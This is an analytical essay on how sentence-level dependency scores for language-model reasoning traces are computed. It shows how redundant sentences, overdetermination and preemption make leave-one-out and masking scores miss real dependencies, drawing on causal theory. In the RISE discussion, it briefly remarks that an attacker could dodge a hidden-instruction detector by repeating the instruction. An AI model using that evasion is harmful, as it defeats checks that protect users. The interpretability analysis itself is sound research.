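# Redundancy and overdetermination in pairwise dependency scores for reasoning traces

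## How sentence-to-sentence dependency scores are computed

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while it works towards an answer. In current reasoning models it can run to thousands of words, and the model conditions each new token (a word or a piece of one) on everything before it. To map how a model reached its answer, researchers usually represent the trace as a graph, in which each step is a node and an arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one that depends on it. They decide where the arrows go by computing pairwise dependency scores. Each score measures how much one target (a later sentence or the final answer) changes when the researcher removes, masks or replaces one source (an earlier sentence).

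Much of this work builds on two scores that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Thought Anchors*, which treats each sentence as a step. In an Alignment Forum post, Bogdan and Macar explain that they chose sentences because a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and a sentence often states a single proposition. This choice is a convention, and other researchers divide the text differently. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, treats headings and bullet points as separate units because the models in that study often write in markdown. With any of these units, influence only runs forwards through the text, so the dependencies form a directed acyclic graph (a graph of one-way arrows with no loops). A trace of 144 sentences, about the average in *Thought Anchors*, has 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 possible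 arrows between sentences.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest score needs one piece of notation. Fix a target, and let N be the set of all sentences before it. For any subset S of N, the value function v(S) is how strongly the target is supported when only the sentences in S are available. The leave-one-out score of sentence i is then

v(N) − v(N∖{i}),

the support with everything in place minus the support with only sentence i missing.

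In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measure how much a sentence supports a target using the log probability that the model assigns to the target's words, averaged over its tokens. They delete the sentence from the trace and run the model once over the remaining text, without generating anything new. The score is the resulting drop in the average. For example, if the average is −0.2 with the full trace and −1.4 after the deletion, the score is 1.2, which means that each token of the target became about 3.3 times less probable on (geometric) average. The score is zero if the average stays the same and negative if the target is more likely without the sentence.

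One such run, or forward pass, covers every target after the deleted sentence, so the number of passes needed for the whole score matrix grows linearly with the number of units. Wei and colleagues then fit a linear model in which each earlier unit, when present, adds a fixed amount to the target's log probability. If units are deleted only one at a time and the regression has no penalty term, each fitted coefficient equals the leave-one-out difference above.

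Leave-one-out takes little compute because it evaluates v on few subsets of the earlier sentences. With twenty earlier sentences, it uses only 21 of the 2²⁰ subsets (a little over a million): the full set and the twenty sets that each omit one sentence.

### Attention suppression

Deleting a sentence changes the text that the model reads. Bogdan and colleagues instead keep the text intact and block the model's access to one sentence. These models are transformers, in which each token gathers information from earlier tokens through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier position contributes. Setting a position's attention score to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights makes its weight exactly zero. *CASE* (2026) describes this operation but uses it to block the answer from attending to the instructions. Bogdan and colleagues block the source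 sentence in all layers and attention heads, for every later token.

They then compare the model's next-token predictions with and without the block, at every token of every later sentence. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take a position with only two possible tokens. If the model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 with the sentence visible, and 0.5 and 0.5 with the sentence blocked, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives 0.51. Dalton, who reuses the method, puts the unblocked distribution first.

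This score fits the leave-one-out pattern if v(S) is defined as minus the divergence between the predictions from the full trace and the predictions from S alone. Then v(N) is zero, and v(N) − v(N∖{i}) is the divergence between the predictions with and without i. Because a divergence is never negative, the score shows that the predictions changed but cannot distinguish a source that makes the target more likely from one that makes it less likely. Dalton similarly warns that a large score means the predictions changed, not necessarily that the answer became less accurate.

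The last step combines the token-level divergences into one number per target sentence. Bogdan and colleagues report that they average the logarithms of the token divergences, which can rank targets differently from a plain average. For example, two targets might have ten tokens each. In target A, the block changes one token a great deal (1 nat) and the other nine hardly at all (0.001 nats each). In target B, it changes every token slightly (0.01 nats each). The plain average is about 0.10 for A and 0.01 for B, so A ranks higher. Averaging logarithms ranks B higher, because it is equivalent to taking the geometric mean, which is about 0.002 for A and 0.01 for B. A calculation step in which a single number depends on the source resembles target A, so this method can rank it below a sentence whose tokens all change slightly.

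Wei and colleagues noticed that the published code for *Thought Anchors* leaves the logarithm out of its KL calculation, and they tested both versions. For each target, they ranked the earlier units by score, deleted the top-ranked ones together, and measured how far the target's log probability fell. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the version without the logarithm did better for all four models. The gap was modest for three of them and large for Qwen3-8B, where that version scored 161 against 99 (higher is better). Their own leave-one-out method scored 167, but the test favours it somewhat because it measures the same drop in log probability that the method estimates. The test does not favour either KL version over the other in this way.

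### Resampling

Bogdan and colleagues' other score lets the model write. They cut the trace just before the source sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times, so that it produces a fresh sentence in the source's place and a fresh continuation after it. They also collect 100 continuations that start after the original sentence. The score for a target is the difference between two frequencies:

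(share of continuations containing the target when the source is kept) − (share containing it when a different sentence takes the source's place).

A continuation almost never reproduces the target word for word, so the test compares meaning. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and the target counts as present if any sentence in the continuation has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The same model is used to check that the replacement differs from the source. Without this check, the comparison can be uninformative, because the reasoning model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Sentences that carry out a calculation came back in similar form more often than plans or expressions of doubt did. An appendix to *Thought Anchors* calls such sentences overdetermined, meaning only that the preceding text leaves the model little else to write at that point. The paper's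 formula includes the check on the replacement, but the pseudocode in the appendix does not.

The scores can be positive or negative. In one trace, the problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The plan to count the 4s in the units place raises the chance of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's." by 0.39. A sentence that sums up all the 4s lowers the chance of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22. Small scores may be noise, because with 100 continuations on each side, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 0.07 when the frequencies are near one half, and the check on meaning increases it by discarding some continuations. Some of the links that Bogdan and colleagues list, such as one of +0.06, are no larger than 0.07.

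### Direct and total effects

The two scores in *Thought Anchors* correspond to different causal effects. Resampling estimates the total effect of having the source sentence in the trace, including its effect through the sentences it leads the model to write before the target. Attention suppression is meant to estimate the direct effect, which is what the source contributes to the target when the sentences in between are held fixed.

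A case study in *Thought Anchors* illustrates the difference. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal, in sentence 33 it states the result, 419,430, and by sentence 41 it has the correct answer, 19. If the model writes something else at position 13, it may never do the conversion, and sentence 33 may never appear, so the total effect of 13 on 33 should be large. With attention suppression, sentences 14 to 32 remain in the context, and sentence 32 already ends in 419,430, so blocking sentence 13 should barely change the prediction of sentence 33.

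Suppression in *Thought Anchors* measures a direct effect only in the sense that the effect does not pass through a change in the written text. *Thought Anchors* blocks the source sentence for all later tokens, so the model also processes the intervening sentences without it. Their wording stays fixed, but the model's internal representation of them changes, and that change can account for some of the measured effect on the target. The narrower mask in *CASE* hides the instructions only from the answer tokens. The reasoning in between keeps the internal states that the model formed with the instructions in view, so any information those states absorbed from the instructions can still reach the answer.

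### The experiment and its results

Bogdan and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and the MATH dataset of competition-style problems. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each, giving 20 traces that averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The analysis stops once the model has settled on an answer, meaning that more than 98% of resampled continuations give the same one.

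The paper's main finding comes from using resampling to measure a sentence's effect on the final answer instead of on a later sentence. Sentences that set a plan or express doubt and backtrack change the distribution of final answers more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, ranks calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues attribute the difference to plans that determine in advance which calculations will follow. Their best example is sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, where the model's expected accuracy jumps after declining from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Forced answering does not detect the jump at all. They repeated the resampling on a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with similar results, but did not repeat the attention suppression.

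They picked out a handful of peaks in the suppression matrix for that trace. Sentence 12, where the model decides to check its 20-bit answer, has strong links to sentence 43, where it reports 19 bits, and sentence 66, where it suggests that leading zeros explain the difference. Sentence 32, the end of the decimal conversion, has strong links to the start of a recheck in sentence 46 and its confirmation in sentence 59. These links seem to give a sensible account of the trace, but it is only one trace, and the people who interpreted the matrix could also read the text.

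Bogdan and colleagues state that attention suppression assumes that next-token predictions capture what a sentence means, and that a model still behaves normally when part of its context is blocked, even though it wasn't trained that way. Resampling requires neither assumption, so they checked whether the two methods' matrices agree. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, with a mean of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, where direct and total effects should differ less, the mean was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

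Bogdan and colleagues call these correlations substantial, given that the scores measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. That seems fair as evidence that both matrices reflect something real, but it gives little reason to trust any single cell. The squared correlations correspond to about 4% and 12% of shared variance in the ranks.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the steps in a trace relate to each other as discourse, tested whether suppression scores can predict the links between steps in the text. On traces from the model QwQ-32B for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores did better than chance but not significantly better than picking the nearest steps. This suggests that distance accounts for much of the agreement between the scores and the links in the text. The result does not refute the scores, because links in the text are not proof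 of causal dependence.

### From scores to graphs and chains

Turning a full matrix of dependency scores into a graph requires a rule for which cells become arrows. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, used a rule that corrects for distance. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and analysed its reasoning in each round. They deleted one sentence at a time, computed the KL divergence at every later token, and averaged it over each later sentence. Because nearby sentences give larger values almost automatically, they divided each score by the average for all pairs in the same trace that were equally far apart. Two sentences got an arrow if their score was at least 8 times that average.

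The average in this rule includes the pair being tested, so at most one in eight pairs at any given distance can reach the threshold, and none can at distances with fewer than eight pairs. The first sentence of a trace therefore can never have an arrow to any of the last seven, however strong the dependency. Because the threshold is relative to the average, a trace full of strong dependencies doesn't necessarily have more arrows than one full of weak ones.

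Tirapongprasert and colleagues give an example from round 14 of a game against an opponent that always cooperates. The sentences about who the opponent is form a dense cluster, and the decision to defect follows in a separate chain. The researchers attribute the cluster to the model reading several parts of the game history, each enough on its own to identify the opponent.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trace a single path through the reasoning rather than a whole graph. They study reinforcement learning that rewards individual reasoning steps, and they needed to know which steps in a trace had mattered for the answer. Starting from the answer, they mask the earlier sentences one at a time and record the answer's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text (the exponential of its average negative log probability). The sentence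 whose removal raises perplexity most becomes the next link. They then look for the sentence with the most influence on that one, and repeat until they reach the passage that the question is about. For a fixed target, the largest rise in perplexity is also the largest drop in average log probability, so each link is the sentence with the highest leave-one-out score.

Every sentence on the path has exactly one parent by construction, but a reasoning step often depends on two earlier sentences. In the base-16 trace, sentence 29 adds 393,216, which the model computed in sentence 23, to 24,576, which it computed in sentence 24. A search of this kind would keep only one of sentences 23 and 24 as the parent.

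The choice affects the results. Nie and colleagues report that when a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions about news articles, only 6% of its traces were free of sentences that the article did not support, compared with 39% of the key paths. Part of that increase is due to length, since a path with fewer sentences is less likely to include an unsupported one. A rule that allowed two parents would give longer paths and probably a lower percentage.

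All these graphs and chains are built from the effect of changing one source sentence at a time, which is a doubtful basis for parts of the base-16 trace. Sentences 8 and 11 both state the 20-bit result that sentence 42 refers back to, so blocking either one leaves the other available to the model. Sentences 50 to 58 repeat the decimal conversion. Bogdan and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of *Thought Anchors*, writing that later sentences may be "overdetermined by different trajectories in a reasoning trace or independent sufficient causes", and they say that their analyses need refinement before they can deal with it fully.

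## Redundancy: several sentences carrying the same information

Sentences 8 and 11 of the base-16 trace are redundant for sentence 42, which needs only one of them. Redundancy in this sense is always relative to a target. Given a set R of other available sentences, sentence i is redundant for a target if two conditions hold:

v(R ∪ {i}) = v(R), and v(S ∪ {i}) > v(S) for some smaller set S within R.

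Adding sentence i changes nothing when all of R is available, but helps when part of R is missing. The second condition rules out irrelevant sentences, which don't help in any context. With real models, the equality holds only approximately.

Two sentences can be interchangeable for one target and not for another. Sentence 32 of the trace reads "419,424+6=419,430", and sentence 33 states that the base-16 number equals 419,430 in decimal. Sentence 35 contains a proposal to take the logarithm of 419,430, which is available from either sentence. Sentence 57, part of the later recheck, arrives at 419,424. That number appears in sentence 32 but not in 33, so 33 cannot replace 32 for this target.

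Redundancy with respect to a target sentence is different from similarity in wording. *CoTJudger* (2026) prompts a language model to find steps that repeat or slightly expand an earlier step, and to treat a step with a new intermediate result as probably not redundant. This definition does not mention a target. Sentences 37 and 38 have the same form, giving the values of 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, but sentence 39 needs both to place 419,430 between them. Sentence 32 produces a new result and sentence 33 puts it into words, but sentence 35 needs only one of them.

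*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated facts in long documents and defines copies by what the answer requires. A strict copy gives the same value for the same entity, and a loose copy supports the same conclusion at a different precision or scope. Passages that establish a fact only when read together are not copies of each other. Matching text is a poor way to find copies. When they accepted every passage containing a key string, they found 88% of the pages with copies, but only 25% of the accepted pages had one. A figure such as "41%" often recurs with an unrelated meaning.

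### Two copies

Suppose that sentences a and b state the same fact, the target needs that fact, and nothing else supplies it.

| Available sentences | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| a only | 1 |
| b only | 1 |
| both | 1 |

The leave-one-out score of a is v({a,b}) − v({b}) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the score of b is also 0. Removing both lowers v by 1 − 0 = 1. The target depends entirely on the fact, but the two scores add up to zero. More precise measurement would not change this, because neither sentence is necessary while the other is present.

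The regression that Wei and colleagues fit to single deletions gives both copies a coefficient of zero, so it predicts full support even when both are missing. They also tested a variant that doubles the number of runs by adding deletions of two randomly chosen units. With 100 units, that adds 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so the chance of testing any particular pair of copies is about 2%. On GSM8K, the variant raised the score for Qwen3-8B only from 166.6 to 168.0. Even with complete data, a model that adds up separate effects cannot reproduce the table. Fitted with equal weight on all four rows, it gives each copy a coefficient of 0.5 and predicts support of 0.25 with neither copy present and 1.25 with both.

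Some researchers consider the two zeros acceptable. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose RISE, a score meant to ignore repetition. For each part of the context, RISE takes the conditional mutual information with the output, which is how much that part reveals about the output once the other parts are known, and divides it by the sum over all parts. They argue that stating an instruction twice should not make it look twice as important or suggest that several independent sources agreed.

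That is a reasonable aim, but giving both copies zero goes further than it requires. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for directions to a café, hears "left" from two people and "right" from a third, and turns left. They want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none. Their formula gives both of them zero because each one's advice is recoverable from the other's, and one of the paper's corollaries confirms this for exact duplicates. This result also conflicts with their claim that adding redundant material leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, since adding an exact copy of a part with a positive score removes that score. They hope to use the method to detect malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, but an attacker could avoid a high score by writing the instruction twice.

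### More copies and imperfect use

Real models do not use every available sentence reliably. Suppose that there are m copies, that the model uses each one with probability q, and that these events are independent. If v is the probability that the model uses at least one available copy, then

v(S) = 1 − (1 − q)^|S|,

where |S| is the number of copies in S. Removing one of the m copies matters only if the model would have used that copy and none of the others, so its leave-one-out score is

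q(1 − q)^(m−1).

With q = 0.9, the scores are as follows.

| Copies | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.999 |

Each extra copy makes the target slightly more secure and cuts the single-sentence score by a factor of ten. The drop is smaller when the model uses copies less reliably. With q = 0.5, the scores for one, two and three copies are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The two-copy score is highest at q = 0.5, so above that value, a model that uses its context more reliably produces lower scores.

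Suppose a researcher draws an arrow wherever the score is at least 0.1. With q = 0.9, a single source gets an arrow, but with two copies neither gets one, and the target seems to depend on neither sentence. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 restores both arrows, but adding a third copy removes them again. A relative threshold has the same problem. Tirapongprasert and colleagues require a score of eight times the average for pairs that are equally far apart. If that average were 0.1, a sole source scoring 0.9 would pass, but two copies scoring 0.09 each would not even reach the average. Nie and colleagues use a search that keeps only the strongest parent, so it would choose any unrelated sentence that scored 0.1 over either copy.

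The result depends on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that half the time the model uses the fact from sentence a and half the time from sentence b, and that it never uses the other copy when one is missing. Removing either sentence then gives a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full effect. Although the text states the fact twice, the two sentences are not redundant for this model, because neither can replace the other.

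*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that finer segmentation exposes more removable text. Duplicate sentences may partly explain this. If sentences 32 and 33 are in the same paragraph, deleting the paragraph removes both statements of the result, while deleting either one alone leaves the other.

### Parallel copies and mediation

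Copies in a trace often depend on each other. In mediation, sentence i states a result, sentence k restates it, and the target takes the result from k, so i affects the target through k. Sentences 32, 33 and 35 could form such a chain, but the same text is also consistent with parallel copies, in which sentence 35 can take the number from either 32 or 33.

Attention suppression keeps the later text fixed, so when a researcher blocks sentence i, the model can still read its content from the restatement in sentence k. The idealised scores depend on where the model can get the fact when it writes the target.

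| Where the model can get the fact | Block i | Block k | Block both |
|---|---|---|---|
| only from k | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| only from i | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| from either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the model gets the fact only from k, the zero for i is correct as a direct effect. The total effect of i, which resampling estimates, can still be large, because without i the model might never have written k. A graph built from the direct scores shows this indirect dependence if it includes the arrows from i to k and from k to the target.

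If the model can get the fact from either sentence, the zero for i is misleading, because it shows only that the model can do without i while k is visible. The same holds for k in reverse, so the graph has no arrow into the target from either sentence. Since i also scores zero under mediation, a researcher has to look at k as well. A large score for k suggests mediation, while a zero for both suggests parallel copies if blocking them together has a large effect. One exception is preemption, in which the model normally uses k but would use i if k were blocked. This gives the same zeros as parallel copies.

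In practice, i may score above zero under mediation, because the mask that Bogdan and colleagues use can also change the model's internal representation of k.

### The problem statement and the model's own knowledge

Some copies of the information are outside the trace. The base-16 trace repeats the number from the question in sentences 0, 5 and 48, among others. Blocking sentence 5 removes little information, because the question remains visible. A score matrix that includes only the sentences of the trace does not show the question as a source.

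Wei and colleagues include the sentences of the problem as sources. For each target, they take the ratio of the average influence of those sentences to the average influence of everything before the target. The ratio is high at the start of the output, falls, and then rises to a second peak between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that models refer back to the problem when checking an answer. Redundancy could explain part of the early fall. Once the trace has restated the problem, deleting the original wording has less effect, even if the model relies on the content just as much.

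The model's knowledge can also duplicate the information in a sentence. Sentence 38 of the trace states that 2¹⁹ is 524,288, which the model may well be able to recall again from its weights. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek et al., 2026) controls for one version of this problem by keeping only questions that the model gets wrong at least four times out of five when it answers without reasoning. This excludes most cases in which the model already knows the final answer, but the model may still know intermediate facts such as the value of 2¹⁹.

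*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule meant to detect the model's own knowledge from low scores. The scores are based on the leave-one-out drop in log probability, which *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates with less computation. The rule sets negative scores to zero and converts the rest into shares of their total. With k segments of context, any segment whose share is below 1/k counts as covered mainly by the model's own knowledge.

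Copies within the context can make this rule give the wrong result. Suppose two of three segments state the same fact and score 0.09 each, while the third states a different fact and scores 0.9. The shares are about 0.08, 0.08 and 0.83, and the cutoff is 0.33. The rule attributes the repeated fact to the model's own knowledge, even if the model could not have produced it without the context.

### The decimal value in the base-16 trace

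The number 419,430 first appears in sentence 32. Sentences 33, 35, 39 and 40 use it again, the recheck produces it in sentence 58, and sentence 60 repeats it. The table applies the formula with q = 0.9 to the later sentences that must include the number, treating every earlier appearance as an equally good copy. The table's scores illustrate the predicted effect of redundancy and were not measured.

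| Target | Earlier sentences with 419,430 | Predicted score of sentence 32 | Predicted effect of removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 32 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 35 | 32, 33 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 39 | 32, 33, 35 | 0.009 | 0.999 |
| 40 | 32, 33, 35, 39 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |
| 60 | 32, 33, 35, 39, 40, 58 | 0.000009 | 0.999999 |

Even the values for sentence 33 are probably too high, because the model could get the number without sentence 32 by adding 6 to the 419,424 in sentence 31. The predicted influence of sentence 32 fades with distance only because the trace keeps repeating the number. Such repetition may cause some of the decline with distance that researchers correct for.

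Sentence 59, "That seems correct", confirms the number without stating it. To confirm it by comparison, the model needs the recomputed value from sentence 58 and the earlier value, which is available in sentences 32, 33, 35, 39 and 40. If those five sentences are redundant, blocking 58 should have a large effect on 59, blocking any one of the five should have little effect, and blocking all five should have a large effect.

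Bogdan and colleagues nevertheless report the links from 32 to 46 and from 32 to 59 as local maxima in their suppression matrix. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction, because even a small score is a local maximum if it exceeds the cells around it. Sentence 32 may also contain something its restatements lack, since it completes the calculation that sentence 46 proposes to check. Blocking sentence 32 can also change how the model represents the later restatements.

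Bogdan and colleagues did not run the joint test. If blocking all five had little effect, the low individual scores would more likely be due to the model writing "That seems correct" after a recalculation regardless of the earlier result than to redundancy.

### Experiments with repeated information

No published experiment appears to plant duplicate sentences in a reasoning trace and measure how far the single-sentence scores fall. The closest evidence is from Sengupta and colleagues, who added redundant material to prompts and retrieved passages and report that RISE gave more stable attributions than standard perturbation methods. But stability doesn't measure how far scores fall, since a method that gives every copy a score of zero can be perfectly stable.

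Yuan and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment by using copies that occur naturally in documents. They gave each model six pages of a document and covered either the passage marked as the source of the answer or every passage they had identified as stating the same fact. For comparison, they also used facts whose key string occurred only in the marked passage. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that each model lost.

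| Model | Marked passage covered, no known copy | Marked passage covered, copy present | All known copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.3 | 13.8 | 69.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.6 | 23.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.7 | 6.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 88.6 | 24.0 | 80.0 |

When a copy was present, covering one passage made the models lose about 3 to 11 times fewer correct answers than when there was no copy. Covering random lines with the same total area as all the known copies changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so missing text alone does not explain the loss in the last column. The facts with and without copies come from different questions, which makes the comparison less clean than one using planted duplicates. The samples are also small, with 25 to 32 correctly answered copy cases per model, and Yuan and colleagues did not select them at random.

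InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance, because too many of their answers survived the masking when the fact had no known copy elsewhere in the input. In most of these cases (8 of 11 for InternVL3 and 14 of 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol), the input did contain another copy, but a search had missed it. Anyone who tries to remove every copy of a fact from a reasoning trace could miss some in the same way.

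Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which removes random combinations of passages and fits a sparse linear model to the results. When copies were present, the marked passage received about a third of the score it received without them, and all the copies together received about as much as a sole source. ContextCite thus recovered the total influence that single removals miss, but divided it among the copies. Yuan and colleagues point out that none of these results show which copy the model read. Removing one passage tests whether that passage is necessary, while testing whether the answer depends on the fact requires removing every passage that states it.

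The available evidence for reasoning traces is indirect. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) tested four models by removing one step at a time and found that at most 8.9% of steps were critical to the answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, the figure was 0%. The paper concludes that more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable, though many of them could still be indispensable as a group. For three of the four models, the critical share was lower on the harder MATH-500 problems than on GSM8K. The paper attributes this to harder problems producing longer traces, in which each step contributes a smaller part of the whole. Longer traces also leave more room for restating results, which would lower the critical share even if the model needed just as much information.

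## Overdetermination and preemption: several sufficient causes

Removing one sentence and checking whether the target still appears applies the counterfactual test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test. Under this test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, and David Lewis developed its modern form in 1973. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks take the test for granted and so inherit its known failures.

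The best-known failure involves two causes that are each sufficient. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match is enough to burn the whole forest down. Removing either match alone would not have saved the forest, so neither match passes the test. Two copies of a fact both score zero for the same reason. But both scores can also be zero when only one of the two causes actually produced the outcome.

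### Four cases in a trace

A made-up trace for the base-16 problem has two sentences that each establish the answer. Sentence A says that 419,430 lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 binary digits. Sentence B, which comes later, says that the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is three digits, and that the other four hexadecimal digits take four binary digits each, for a total of 3 + 16 = 19. The target is the final answer.

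In symmetric overdetermination, the model draws on both derivations, and either would have been enough.

In late preemption, both derivations are in the trace, but the model takes the answer from A and would use B only if A were masked. The standard illustration is a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if Suzy had not thrown hers.

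In early preemption, the trace contains A but not the backup, B, because B was unnecessary once the model had written A. Without A, the model would have written B and still reached 19.

Duplication is a separate case, in which B only restates A, as in "So that's 19 binary digits." If A had contained an arithmetic error, B would probably have repeated it, while an independent derivation would not have.

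The table gives idealised results for these cases, where 1 means the answer is lost and 0 means it is kept. The last column assumes the model still finds derivation B when A is gone, except under duplication, where it has no other route to the answer.

| Case | Mask A, text fixed | Mask B, text fixed | Mask both | Replace A and let the model continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
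| Late preemption | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Early preemption | 1 | no B | no B | 0 |
| Duplication | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In early preemption, masking A detects the dependence on A because B is not in the trace, but resampling does not, because the model can write B instead. Under duplication, resampling detects the dependence and masking does not. Symmetric overdetermination and late preemption give the same result in every column because they differ only in what happens inside the model.

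Lewis had a partial answer to preemption. He counted C as a cause of E if a chain of events links them and each event depends on the one before. Suppose that a plan to convert to decimal led the model to write A, and that without the plan it would have written B. The answer does not depend on the plan, but it depends on A, and A depends on the plan, so a chain links the plan to the answer. In late preemption there is no such chain. Halpern and Pearl point out that once Billy's rock is on its way, whether the bottle is broken a moment later no longer depends on whether Suzy's rock broke it first.

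Chains of dependence can also link an event to an outcome it did not cause. Mueller repeats another example of Hall's, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Similarly, a slip in a trace can prompt a correction that the right answer then depends on, even though the model would have been right without the slip. Nie and colleagues' search follows the strongest link back from the answer, so its path could include that slip. Mueller recommends treating each arrow as a local relationship and drawing no conclusion about sentences further apart, unless all influence between them must pass through the sentence in the middle.

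### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

One way to repair the test is to ask whether a cause is necessary within some smaller set of conditions instead of within everything that happened. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) took this approach to a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have started the fire alone, and the fire could have started in other ways. But together with certain other conditions the short circuit was sufficient, and those conditions would not have produced the fire without it. Mackie called such a cause an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or INUS condition. According to Strevens (2007), Mackie's 1974 version replaces "necessary" with "non-redundant". That wording suits traces, since a sentence that is redundant in the full trace can be non-redundant in a smaller part of it.

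Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed a closely related legal test, the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to Mackie and to an almost identical test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, defend it against the but-for test by arguing that a cause need only be necessary in this weak sense, as long as the set it belongs to is sufficient in a strong sense.

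The test is easy to state with the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if the sentences in S are enough for the answer and 0 if they are not. Sentence i passes if there is some set S containing i such that

v(S) = 1 and v(S∖{i}) = 0.

Sentence A passes with S = {A}, and B passes with S = {B}. A filler sentence such as "Let me think" fails for every S. When v takes only these two values, any sentence that is redundant for a target passes the test, because a redundant sentence must, by definition, help in some smaller set.

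The weak point is preemption. In the late-preemption case, {B} is still a sufficient set, so B passes although the model never used it. In Wright's example, which Halpern and Pearl discuss, two fires approach a house, and the first burns it down before the second arrives. A natural reply is that the second fire is sufficient only if the house is still standing when it arrives, and it is not. The matching condition for B would be that the model had not already taken the answer from A. The values v(S) don't show whether that condition holds, because they record only whether the answer survives when some sentences are missing.

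### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl describe a situation with variables and structural equations, each of which determines one variable from the values of others. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value. For the made-up trace, let A and B each be 1 if its sentence is available and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if the model answers 19 and 0 otherwise. Then T = max(A, B) if either sentence is enough, and T = min(A, B) if the model needs both.

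Under their 2005 definition, an event X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a setting of some other variables, under which changing X would prevent the outcome. The contingency must not bring about the outcome's dependence on X by interfering with the process that was actually at work. As long as X keeps its actual value, the outcome has to hold under any part of the contingency, even if some of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
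3. X is minimal, so it includes nothing that the other conditions do not require.

When T = max(A, B), T depends on A under the contingency B = 0, and T is still 1 if A stays in place, so A is a cause. By the same argument, B is also a cause. When T = min(A, B), both are causes because removing either one changes the answer.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricts the contingencies to those that freeze other variables at their actual values. Since B was actually 1, the contingency B = 0 is no longer available, and removing A alone does not change the answer. The answer changes only if both sentences are removed, so the cause is their conjunction, and each sentence is part of a cause.

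| Equation for the answer | Causes, 2005 definition | Causes, 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| max(A, B): either is enough | A; B | A and B together |
| min(A, B): both are needed | A; B | A; B |

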